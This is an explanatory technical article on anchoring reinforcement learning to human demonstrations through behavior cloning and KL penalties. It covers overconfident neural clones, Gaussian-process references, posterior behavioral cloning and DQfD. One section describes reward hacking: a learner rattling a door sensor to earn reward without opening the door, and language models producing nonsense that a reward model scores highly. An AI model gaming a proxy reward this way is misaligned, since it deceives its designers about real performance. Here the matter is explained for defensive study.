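# Anchoring reinforcement learning to demonstrations with behavior cloning and KL penalties

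## What it means to anchor reinforcement learning to demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Anchoring it to demonstrations means also training the program to stay close to the recorded behavior of a person, or another controller, that already does the task. Engineers do this with robots, game-playing programs and chatbots. One reason is that trial and error alone is slow and sometimes breaks things. Another is that designers can seldom write down a reward that captures everything they want, and a program trained only on a faulty reward may learn to score well without doing anything useful.

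### A robot learns to open a door

A robot arm is learning to open a door with a lever handle. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the angles of the joints, the position of the gripper, and how far down the lever is. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training changes this policy. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted for delay. With a discount of 1% per step, opening the door after 50 steps gives a return of about 0.61, and opening it after 100 steps gives about 0.37.

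A reward like this comes late. The decisive movement may have happened forty steps before the door swung open, and the reward alone does not show which movement it was. Many algorithms therefore train a *critic*, a second model that estimates the future reward following a given action in a given state, $Q(s,a)$. The average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy would take is the value of the state, $V(s)$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference:

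$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the gripper is resting on the lever. The critic estimates a value of 0.7 for pressing down and 0.1 for pulling straight away, and the policy chooses each action half the time. The state's value is then 0.4, so pressing has an advantage of +0.3 and pulling has an advantage of −0.3. Training therefore shifts probability toward pressing.

All of this assumes that the robot sometimes opens the door. A robot that starts with random movements rarely does, so it rarely receives a reward, and some of its movements will bend the lever or hit a bystander. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), lists costly or unsafe exploration among the reasons for using demonstrations. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2017), similarly objects that the algorithms of its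 day typically reached good behavior only after many millions of steps of very poor performance. That is tolerable in a simulator, but most real systems do not have an accurate one.

### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest use of demonstrations leaves reward out altogether. A person guides the arm through the task a few dozen times, and *behavior cloning* trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state, by minimizing

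$$-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

over the recorded pairs. For small problems with a countable set of states, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper, gives the resulting policy in closed form. The clone's probability for an action is $(N(s,a)+1)/(N(s)+A)$, where $N$ counts how often the recordings contain the state, or the state together with the action, and $A$ is here the number of possible actions. If eight recordings pass through a state with two possible actions, and the person pressed the lever in seven of them, the clone presses with probability 0.8. In a state that no recording contains, the same formula gives one half for each action. The clone is guessing.

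The clone eventually reaches a situation that the demonstrations don't cover and has to guess. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to observations that the demonstrations do not contain. If the gripper lands a centimeter off the lever, its next movement is less reliable than the last. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that these errors compound, because unfamiliar states make the clone less accurate and the extra errors lead to even less familiar states.

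Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps, and a mistake spoils every step after it. A mistake spoils about T/2 steps on average, so the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 steps. With a 1% mistake rate, this estimate gives a loss of about half a step on a ten-step task and about fifty steps on a hundred-step task. This quadratic growth is a classic result about imitation, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) invokes it for language models that operate websites.

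The classic result is too pessimistic in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced part of the problem to earlier theory's practice of scoring a clone by counting its wrong predictions. They proved that with the logarithmic loss above, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length, and does not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. The proof assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given state, a single policy for all time steps, and a class of models that can represent the demonstrator exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task. If the demonstrator's actions vary in the same state, the shortfall can still grow quadratically.

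The worst case is worse in motor control. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors there can compound exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. The simulated walker, also a motor-control task, showed no such growth, so exponential compounding is a risk to guard against but not the rule. I would still not count on a door-opening arm's clone to recover from a bad grasp.

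Even a flawless clone only matches the demonstrator. If the person needlessly re-grips the lever each time, the robot will too, because the cloning loss doesn't include reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe training only on the recordings with the highest return, which helps a little by bringing the clone closer to the demonstrator's better performances. Another remedy, DAgger, has the demonstrator supply the right action in the states that the learner itself reaches. This corrects much of the drift, but the demonstrator has to be available throughout training. A learner that only imitates can also never improve beyond the expert, as Hester and colleagues point out, so it needs reward to do better.

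### How far one policy is from another

Combining reward with imitation takes some measure of how far the learner has moved from the demonstrated behavior. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. Let the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fixed policy that the learner has to stay near, be a clone that presses the lever with probability 0.9 and lifts it with probability 0.1. The learner $\pi$ has drifted to doing each half of the time. With natural logarithms,

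$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

More lopsided cases bring out the difference.

| Reference (press / lift) | Learner (press / lift) | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
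| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is large when the learner π often does something that the reference π_ref almost never does, but it increases little when the learner drops one of the reference's rarer behaviors. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is large when the learner almost never does something that the reference does, and *TMPO* (2026) states that this divergence goes to infinity as the learner's probability for that outcome goes to zero. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the customary names, *reverse KL* for the first and *forward KL* for the second.

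In practice, the choice between forward and reverse KL depends mostly on which samples are available. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that reverse KL needs actions drawn from the learner, which reinforcement learning produces anyway, whereas an unbiased gradient of forward KL needs samples from the reference. Demonstrations are samples from the demonstrator, and minimizing forward KL from them is equivalent to behavior cloning, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes for language models. A single project therefore often uses forward KL to train the clone and reverse KL to keep the learner close to it. There is little direct evidence on which performs better, but in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small language model on mathematics, probably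 because forward KL kept the model's choices more varied than the task rewarded.

A drawback of reverse KL is that it barely penalizes the robot for forgetting a trick the person used only rarely, such as one for opening a jammed latch.

### The anchored objective

Anchored reinforcement learning in its plainest form maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

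where $R$ is the return and the coefficient β sets the strength of the anchor. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out this objective alongside the version with forward KL. In a task of many steps, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* sums the divergence over the steps of an attempt and averages it over attempts by the learner, so the penalty applies in the states that the learner actually visits.

At β = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as β grows the best policy approaches the clone. Between these extremes, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference. Suppose the latch is worn, so that pressing the lever opens the door half of the time and lifting it always does. The clone, which presses with probability 0.9 and lifts with probability 0.1, succeeds 55% of the time. A learner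 that lifts half of the time succeeds 75% of the time. With β = 0.3, this gain of 0.20 exceeds the KL penalty of 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ 0.15. Lifting every time would gain 0.45 but incur a penalty of 0.3 × 2.30 ≈ 0.69, so the learner stops partway.

A KL penalty is one of three common kinds of anchor. An *imitation loss* adds the cloning objective, or something like it, to the learner's own loss, so each update also pulls the policy toward the demonstrated actions. *Advantage weighting* trains on recorded actions, as cloning does, but gives more weight to actions the critic rates higher. A *KL penalty* penalizes the learner for diverging from a reference policy, as in the formula above. These categories overlap, since one can also treat the KL penalty as an extra reward for acting like the clone.

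### Two jobs and their price

People use an anchor for two purposes. One is to help the learner find reward without causing damage along the way. For example, a robot learning to open a door will succeed on some early attempts if it starts near a competent clone, and it can learn from those successes. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* shows that, for the two classes of problem it analyzes, the number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal policy is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The theorem assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator. It bounds only the number of trials, so it gives little information about how much damage one trial can do.

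The other job is to stop the learner from exploiting a flawed reward. The designers want an open and undamaged door, which is the *true reward* here, but training optimizes a *proxy reward*, perhaps the reading of a sensor on the hinge. If lifting the lever shakes the sensor and produces a false "open" reading, the learner earns reward for lifting the lever without opening the door. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training chatbots with human judgments, describes how the measured reward typically keeps rising in such failures while actual quality eventually falls. A language model, for example, can end up producing nonsense text that a learned reward model scores highly.

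Whether the anchor can be removed during training depends on its purpose. If the reward is sound and the learner only needs help finding it, the anchor is no longer needed once the learner has done so. But when the reward is faulty, further training tends to uncover more of its faults, and removing the anchor takes away the protection just when the learner is best at exploiting them.

The penalty also does not depend on the true reward. Suppose that in the worn-latch example, lifting rattles the sensor instead of opening the door. If the sensor gives reward at the same rates, every number in the calculation stays the same, and with β = 0.3 the learner again moves partway toward lifting. An anchor that holds back an exploit therefore also holds back a real improvement of the same size and novelty. If the reference gives an action probability zero, the penalty for it is infinite, and the learner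 can never adopt it, however good it is. The "+1" in the counting formula for the clone avoids this by giving every action some small probability.

### From robots and games to language models

Hester and colleagues trace the combination of reinforcement learning and demonstrations back to Stefan Schaal, who in 1996 let robot learners train on demonstrations before they practiced. He found only one case where this helped, which was balancing a pole on a cart. In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin trained a single model both to predict the demonstrator's action and to estimate future reward. AlphaGo, the 2016 Go program, first learned to predict 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations applied the joint imitation and value loss to a large set of Atari games in 2017, and robotics papers in 2018 pulled the learner toward a behavior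 clone during reinforcement learning.

Language model training adopted the last of these ideas. The state is the text so far, an action is the next fragment of a word, and supervised training on written example answers is behavior cloning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, credits Jaques and colleagues (2019) with proposing to keep a copy of the initial model and penalize KL divergence from it. This penalty then became a standard part of training chatbots on human preferences. The early robot and game researchers had mostly wanted learning to start faster, but in chatbot training, according to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), the purpose is to prevent reward hacking and preserve the model's command of language.

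## Preparing the demonstrations and training the reference policy

A KL penalty pulls the learner toward the cloned policy's behavior, even in states that the demonstrations barely cover. Most problems with reference policies come from those states. Engineers can find many of these problems before reinforcement learning starts by checking the demonstrations and then the model trained on them.

### Checking the recordings

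The total number of recordings matters less than how many cover each situation where the robot has to choose. Fifty recordings of door opening may include only two with a jammed latch. Each recording also shows only one choice per moment, with no trace of what else the person might have done. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes the narrow behavior of cloned robot policies to datasets built this way, and recommends recording several samples for the same condition. This is easy when the demonstrator is a program but laborious when a person has to reset the door each time. *EgoGuide* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations without a robot, estimates before each recording whether the current starting state adds to the dataset's coverage. It also lets people start partway through a task, so the later stages get varied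 starting points too.

Demonstration quality is hard to judge. Smoothness of motion is a common score, but *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scores based on the actions alone miss the structural defects that make clones worse. *CUPID* (2025) found that filtering by intuitive measures sometimes produced a worse clone than picking recordings at random. It instead trains a clone, runs it, and estimates how each recording affected the return. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) scores recordings by how much the states reveal about the actions, which worked better than several earlier scores. A robot that stands still has very predictable actions, so the paper advises cutting out pauses before scoring. The method also assumes that every recording completes the task.

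Filtering can reduce the demonstrations' coverage. A smoothness filter might discard a recording in which the person fumbles the grasp and recovers, but that may be the only recording that shows what to do when the gripper lands a centimeter off the lever.

We should also check whether the demonstrator knew something that the learner can't observe. *Physical AI* points out that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact state uncertain. Suppose the latch jams on one door in five, and the robot must lift the lever to open a jammed door but press it to open the others. A person guiding the arm by hand feels the jam and always chooses correctly. A clone with only a camera gets the same picture either way, so it learns to lift 20% of the time on every door. Its first movement is right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of doors, less than the 80% it would get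 by always pressing. More recordings won't fix this, but a force sensor on the gripper would. Having the person work only from the robot's camera image would at least remove the mismatch between what the person and the robot can observe.

Finally, the demonstrator may have been pursuing something other than the training reward. A quick test is to score the recordings with that reward. If a careful demonstrator opens the door slowly so that it doesn't hit the wall, and the reward discounts for delay, good recordings will score badly. The reward may omit something the designers care about, in which case the anchor is valuable, or the demonstrator may have had an unnecessary habit, which the anchor will preserve and so lower the learner's reward. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to ask the demonstrator.

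### What counting would do

In a problem with a countable set of states, the clone follows the smoothed count formula, $(N(s,a)+1)/(N(s)+A)$. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* obtains it by adding $\sum_a \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)}$ to the cloning loss in every state, which has the same effect as one imaginary recording of each action. The clone then becomes strict only as evidence accumulates:

| Recordings through the state, all pressing | Clone's probability of lifting | KL penalty for always lifting, before β |
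|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

As in this table, a good reference policy should constrain the learner strongly where the person's choice is well documented and barely at all where nobody recorded anything.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also bounds how far such a clone is from the expert. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per attempt and $N$ demonstrations, the divergence summed over an attempt satisfies, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

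$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi_{\mathrm{expert}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \lesssim \frac{SAH}{N}$$

Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The paper's theorem on the number of trials builds on this result.

The general version of the bound assumes that the demonstrations are independent attempts by one fixed expert. It also assumes that the class of candidate policies is not too large and that every policy in it gives every action at least some minimum probability. The class must also contain a slightly randomized version of the expert, one that picks a random action a small fraction of the time. The paper assumes that the expert is nearly optimal, so that the demonstrations are worth having, but the bound measures only closeness to the expert, regardless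 of how good the expert is.

The bound's rate is more useful than its constants, which are too loose to help decide how many demonstrations to collect. For ten states, two actions, ten steps and a 5% chance of failure, the full formula bounds the divergence at about 300 with 1,000 demonstrations. But the divergence can't exceed about 69, because the smoothed clone gives every action a probability of at least 1/1,002.

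The bound also averages over the states the expert visits, whereas a KL penalty applies in the states the learner visits. Early in training, many of these are states no expert would have reached. In a finite problem, the smoothed formula handles them sensibly by giving every action equal probability. But motor commands are continuous and a robot rarely reaches exactly the same state twice, so engineers train a neural network instead of counting.

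### Neural-network clones become falsely certain

For continuous actions, the cloned policy is usually a network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded actions. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined this variance on a simulated door-opening task. It was fairly small along the recorded trajectories and collapsed to nearly zero elsewhere, where it kept falling as training continued.

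This is the opposite of what happens with the counting table. The likelihood depends only on recorded states, so training doesn't reward the network for being uncertain in other states. Rudner and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network using its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians shows why this matters. If the learner has mean μ and variance σ², and the reference has mean $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2$, then for a single motor

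$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The squared gap between the means is divided by the reference variance. If the learner's mean command differs from the clone's by 0.3, the squared gap is 0.09.

| Reference variance | Squared-gap part of the KL | Gradient with respect to the action, at a gap of 0.3 |
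|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 45 | 300 |

The last column is the size of the gradient of the reference's log-probability, which is the gap divided by the variance. The policy update includes this gradient multiplied by β. Rudner and colleagues proved that the update grows without limit as the reference variance approaches zero if the gap stays fixed.

With β = 0.01, a divergence of 45 gives a penalty of 0.45 for one step, nearly half of the reward of 1 for opening the door. The learner receives this penalty for departing from a mean command that the clone produced in a state where it had no data. An overconfident reference also discourages the learner from varying its actions. If the reference variance is 0.001, a learner with the same mean and a variance of 0.01 still has a divergence of about 3.3, which falls to zero only if the learner's variance also shrinks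 to 0.001.

Rudner and colleagues tested the mechanism separately from the quality of the clone's mean. On simulated walking and running robots, they fixed the reference's mean at a policy that reached 60% of the best performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance decreased, the KL penalty and the gradients, including the critic's, exploded, and the learner's returns dropped or stopped improving. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow. The mean was identical in every run, so the differences must come from the variance.

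### Repairs that don't work

Putting a floor on the variance is not enough. All the ordinary neural-network and ensemble clones in the paper's experiments had one, at about 0.01, and they still failed. A floor stops the penalty from growing without limit, but a gap of 0.3 at the floor still adds 4.5 to it, and the penalty still pulls the learner toward a poor mean. The variance needs to rise away from the data, so that the pull fades where the clone's predictions are worthless.

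Another option is to reward the clone for randomness during training, but this helped only partly. The clone's variance stayed high near the demonstrations and low on unseen states, except in scattered regions away from the data. Penalizing large network weights didn't help, and strong penalties made the clone fit the recorded actions badly.

Using a distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian makes the gradient explode less severely. With a Laplace distribution, the gradient grows in proportion to one over the scale instead of one over its square. But the scale still shrinks in states far from the demonstrations, and the resulting agent learned no meaningful behavior on the door task or a pen-turning task.

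Ensembles are the most plausible of the failed fixes. Separately trained networks should make different predictions where they have no data, and the spread of those predictions can serve as the variance. But in Rudner and colleagues' plots, the ensemble's variance still collapsed in some regions away from the demonstrations, and an anchored learner will eventually reach one of them.

### Gaussian processes as reference policies

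The remedy in the paper is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts by comparing a new state with every recorded one. A kernel function $k(s,s')$ measures how similar two states are. Writing $\bar S$ for the recorded states, the variance at a new state is

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,\bar S)\,k(\bar S,\bar S)^{-1}\,k(\bar S,s)$$

The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is the part that nearby recordings explain. At points far from all recordings, the second term vanishes, leaving the full variance.

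With one recorded state, no noise, a starting variance of 1 and the common squared-exponential kernel, this simplifies to $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the recording and $\ell$ is the length over which the kernel treats states as similar. The same gap of 0.3 now costs very different amounts:

| Distance from the recording (d/ℓ) | Reference variance | Squared-gap part of the KL |
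|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Close to the recording, the anchor is as strong as with a neural clone at variance 0.01. Two lengths away it has almost gone.

Rudner and colleagues used this reference with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. In the door task, a simulated five-fingered hand must unlatch a door and pull it open, and it is rewarded only for success. They had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, which solved the task but were not fully optimal. The learner reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice. AWAC, a strong earlier method that weights recorded actions by their advantage, needed about four times as many steps to reach that rate and was less stable, while most other methods learned nothing useful.

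That comparison doesn't yet show that the variance was responsible, because a Gaussian process might just have a better mean. So the authors gave several references the same mean, which succeeds about 80% of the time by itself, and changed only the variance. With variances from neural-network methods, including ensembles, the learner reached at most about 20% success and then got worse. With the Gaussian process variance, it reached nearly 100%. This is the paper's most persuasive result, and it shows that training with a badly calibrated anchor can be worse than no further training.

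The effect varies in severity. On a simulated running robot with 15 demonstrations, ensembles and another neural-network method for estimating uncertainty were competitive with the Gaussian process, which still had the highest return. The Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with all 15.

The main cost is computing time. Evaluating the reference takes time that grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. Rudner and colleagues timed one round of training on a single consumer graphics card:

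| Task and recorded steps | Neural clone | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Door, 1,000 | 19.6 s | 23.8 s |
| Door, 5,000 | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |
| Running robot, 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
| Running robot, 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| Running robot, 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |

The authors call the increase modest, which is fair for the door task's 5,000 steps, where a round takes about 70% longer. At 15,000 steps, a round takes nearly four times as long, and modern robot datasets are much larger than that. The tasks also used compact state descriptions (39 numbers for the door), and the authors leave camera images to future work.

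Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, used a method that does extend to images. They kept a neural network but designed its architecture so that the clone approximately returns to a broad prior distribution away from the data. They then defined the reward as a coefficient times the logarithm of the clone's probability for an action divided by the prior's. A recorded action should get a positive reward, and a different action in the same state a negative one. In unrecorded states the clone should match the prior, so the reward is zero. If the clone were falsely certain in those states, it would produce large rewards and penalties with no data to support them. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the approach to larger pretrained robot policies.

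### Posterior Behavioral Cloning

A clone can also be too narrow in states that the recordings do contain. Suppose the demonstrator lifts the lever 10% of the time in some state, and eight recordings pass through it. The chance that none of them shows a lift is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If none does, a clone that copies the observed frequencies will never lift the lever in that state. A learner that practices by sampling from the clone will never try lifting either, so it can't learn whether lifting is the better action.

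Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, made this precise. A clone *covers* the demonstrator with parameter $c$ if, in every state and for every action,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \;\ge\; c \cdot \pi_{\mathrm{demonstrator}}(a \mid s)$$

With $c = 0.1$, the learner needs up to ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to come across a given action. Plain cloning can have $c = 0$. The paper gives an example where, when the dataset is too small, there is at least a 50% chance that no amount of practice with the clone leads to a near-optimal policy.

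Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere is a poor solution to the coverage problem, because the noise must shrink as the dataset grows to keep the clone as good as before, and the rare actions become correspondingly rare. The paper proposes adding noise only where the demonstrator's behavior is uncertain. Its method initially treats every possible demonstrator as equally likely, updates on the recordings, and averages over the demonstrators that remain plausible. In a recorded state of a finite problem, this gives exactly the smoothed count formula.

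The policy in the theorem is the plain clone with a small share of this averaged policy, or a slightly regularized version of it, mixed in. It keeps the plain clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with $c$ of roughly $1/(A+H)$. Common actions can need somewhat more samples. In the lever example, with two actions and fifty steps, the mixing share is about 1/50, so the clone lifts about once in 500 visits instead of never. That is still rare, but provably no method with the same performance guarantee can do much better than $1/A$.

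For robots, the recipe has three steps:

1. Train several simple networks to predict the recorded actions, each on a random resample of the demonstrations.
2. In each recorded state, measure how much their predictions disagree.
3. Train the final clone on the recorded actions plus random noise whose spread matches the disagreement. The noise is fresh in every batch.

Preparing the demonstrations and training the reference policy do not require reinforcement learning. In all the experiments, the final clone was a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can represent complicated distributions.

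The broadest test covered 16 simulated kitchen tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each. A critic learned from the clone's 1,000 or 2,000 attempts at each task. At test time, the robot sampled 32 actions from the clone at each step and took the one the critic rated highest. The table compares this method's success rates with those of a plain clone and a clone trained with the same noise everywhere.

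| | Plain clone | Uniform noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| With critic, 1,000 attempts | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| With critic, 2,000 attempts | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

Uniform noise alone accounts for over 40% of the gain. On one of the three single-task benchmarks, it did slightly better than posterior cloning after 1,000 attempts. Posterior cloning did better in most of the other comparisons. With two algorithms that fine-tune the policy by reinforcement learning, it reached 75% success on some tasks with about half as many samples as plain cloning.

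A further experiment used a real robot arm and ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the plain clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. On a new task, picking up a banana, the plain clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. These results are less certain than the simulated ones because each count comes from only 20 trials and reflects the best setting found for each method.

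One ablation in the paper complicates this explanation. On a simulated lifting task, the authors varied which clone gathered practice data and which proposed actions at test time. Gathering data with the plain clone and proposing actions with the posterior clone succeeded 82.7% of the time, about the same as using the posterior clone for both (81.3%). The reverse arrangement succeeded only 29.4% of the time, well below the 68.1% for using the plain clone for both. In this setup, the benefit came from giving the critic a wider choice of actions, and exploring with the posterior clone added nothing.

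More data reduces the advantage of posterior cloning. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated task of fitting a square nut, plain cloning did as well as posterior cloning when the policies were fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The theory predicts this, since the noise disappears as the uncertainty does. Too much noise made the clone worse both before and after fine-tuning.

None of the three improvement methods, as the paper describes them, adds a KL penalty toward the clone, so these experiments don't establish that a posterior clone makes a good anchor. The recipe also leaves a gap for anchoring, because it adds noise only to recorded actions in recorded states, and the width of the clone's action distribution in other states still depends on how the network generalizes. Ensembles succeeded here and failed for Rudner and colleagues, probably because the two papers used them for different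 purposes. Here the ensemble only has to identify which recorded states have little data, whereas an anchor would have to be uncertain everywhere the learner might go.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *TMRL* that adding independent noise to each action often makes the robot dither. They instead add noise to the clone's inputs during training, so that in an unfamiliar situation it reuses whole movements from similar ones. A second policy then learns how much input noise to use at each moment. They report that this made fine-tuning work on real manipulation tasks in under an hour, while the baseline's success rate stayed near zero. The drawback of anchoring to a clone with a wider action distribution is that it allows more odd actions in new situations.

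### Testing the reference policy before using it

The data set aside for testing the clone should be whole recordings rather than individual steps, because neighboring steps are almost identical. The test is to look up the probability (or density) that the clone gives each held-out action, paying more attention to the lowest values than to the average. A near-zero value for an action the demonstrator took means that the anchor will penalize the learner for taking it too. The average can mislead. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite research on language models in which a lower cloning loss sometimes went with worse results after fine-tuning.

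The next step is to run the clone on the task and record its success rate. A clone can predict held-out actions well and still fail once its own small errors lead it into states the demonstrations don't cover. If it never succeeds, the learner will start with no successful behavior to reinforce.

Training two or three clones on the same data with different random seeds is also worthwhile. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that actions sampled from one clone clustered tightly, while those pooled from three spread much more widely. If the pooled actions vary much more than any one clone's, each clone's action distribution is narrower than the data justify.

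The most important test for a KL anchor is whether the clone's variance rises with distance from the demonstrations. This can be checked by shifting the gripper in recorded states by one, two and five centimeters and plotting the variance at each distance. If the variance falls or stays at its floor, the clone has the fault that Rudner and colleagues described. For a clone over discrete actions, the equivalent test is whether its probabilities become more even.

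The final step is to compute the penalty in units of reward by letting a slightly randomized copy of the clone attempt the task and adding up β times the KL divergence over each attempt. If the penalty for a single step off the recorded path is as large as the reward for opening the door, training will go badly. Lowering β is the wrong repair because it shrinks the penalty by the same factor everywhere. If the clone's variance is 0.01 near the recordings and 0.001 away from them, the same deviation from the clone's mean action is penalized ten times as heavily away from the recordings, where the clone is least reliable.

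## Adding an imitation loss to the learner

An imitation loss trains the learner directly on the recorded actions. It uses no reference policy, so an overconfident clone can't distort the anchor in unfamiliar states. But the loss doesn't directly constrain the learner in those states, because it is computed only on the states and actions in the demonstrations.

### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

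The method of Hester and colleagues, called DQfD for short, builds on Q-learning, which has no separate policy. A network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every available action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a random one 1% of the time. To train the network, the program replays a remembered step, consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and moves its estimate toward the target

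$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ is the discount factor. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

DQfD first trains the network on 750,000 batches of recorded steps without playing. Using only the Q-learning target in this phase would produce unreliable values. Suppose the person always pressed the lever when the gripper was resting on it, and the untrained network happens to estimate 0.3 for pressing and 0.9 for lifting. The target uses the higher estimate. With a discount of 1% per step, the value of the previous step moves toward 0.89, the one before that toward 0.88, and so on back through the recording. A robot that was practicing would soon try lifting, see it fail and lower the estimate. The recordings contain no lifts, so nothing corrects the 0.9, and the values of the earlier steps come to depend on an arbitrary initial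 estimate.

DQfD prevents this with a *margin loss*, which Hester and colleagues took from earlier work by Piot, Geist and Pietquin:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + m(a) \right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrated action, and the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. For example:

| Action | Estimated value | Value plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| Press (demonstrated) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
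| Lift | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Pull away | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training lowers the value of lifting and raises the value of pressing until pressing leads by at least 0.8, when the loss reaches zero. Pulling away contributes nothing because it already trails pressing by more than 0.8. Once pressing has the highest value, the maximum in the Q-learning target is the value of an action whose consequences the recordings contain.

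The margin loss alone would make the program imitate, but it doesn't relate the value of one state to the value of the next, so Q-learning would have nothing sound to build on. Pre-training therefore minimizes four losses together:

$$J(Q) = J_1(Q) + \lambda_1 J_{10}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

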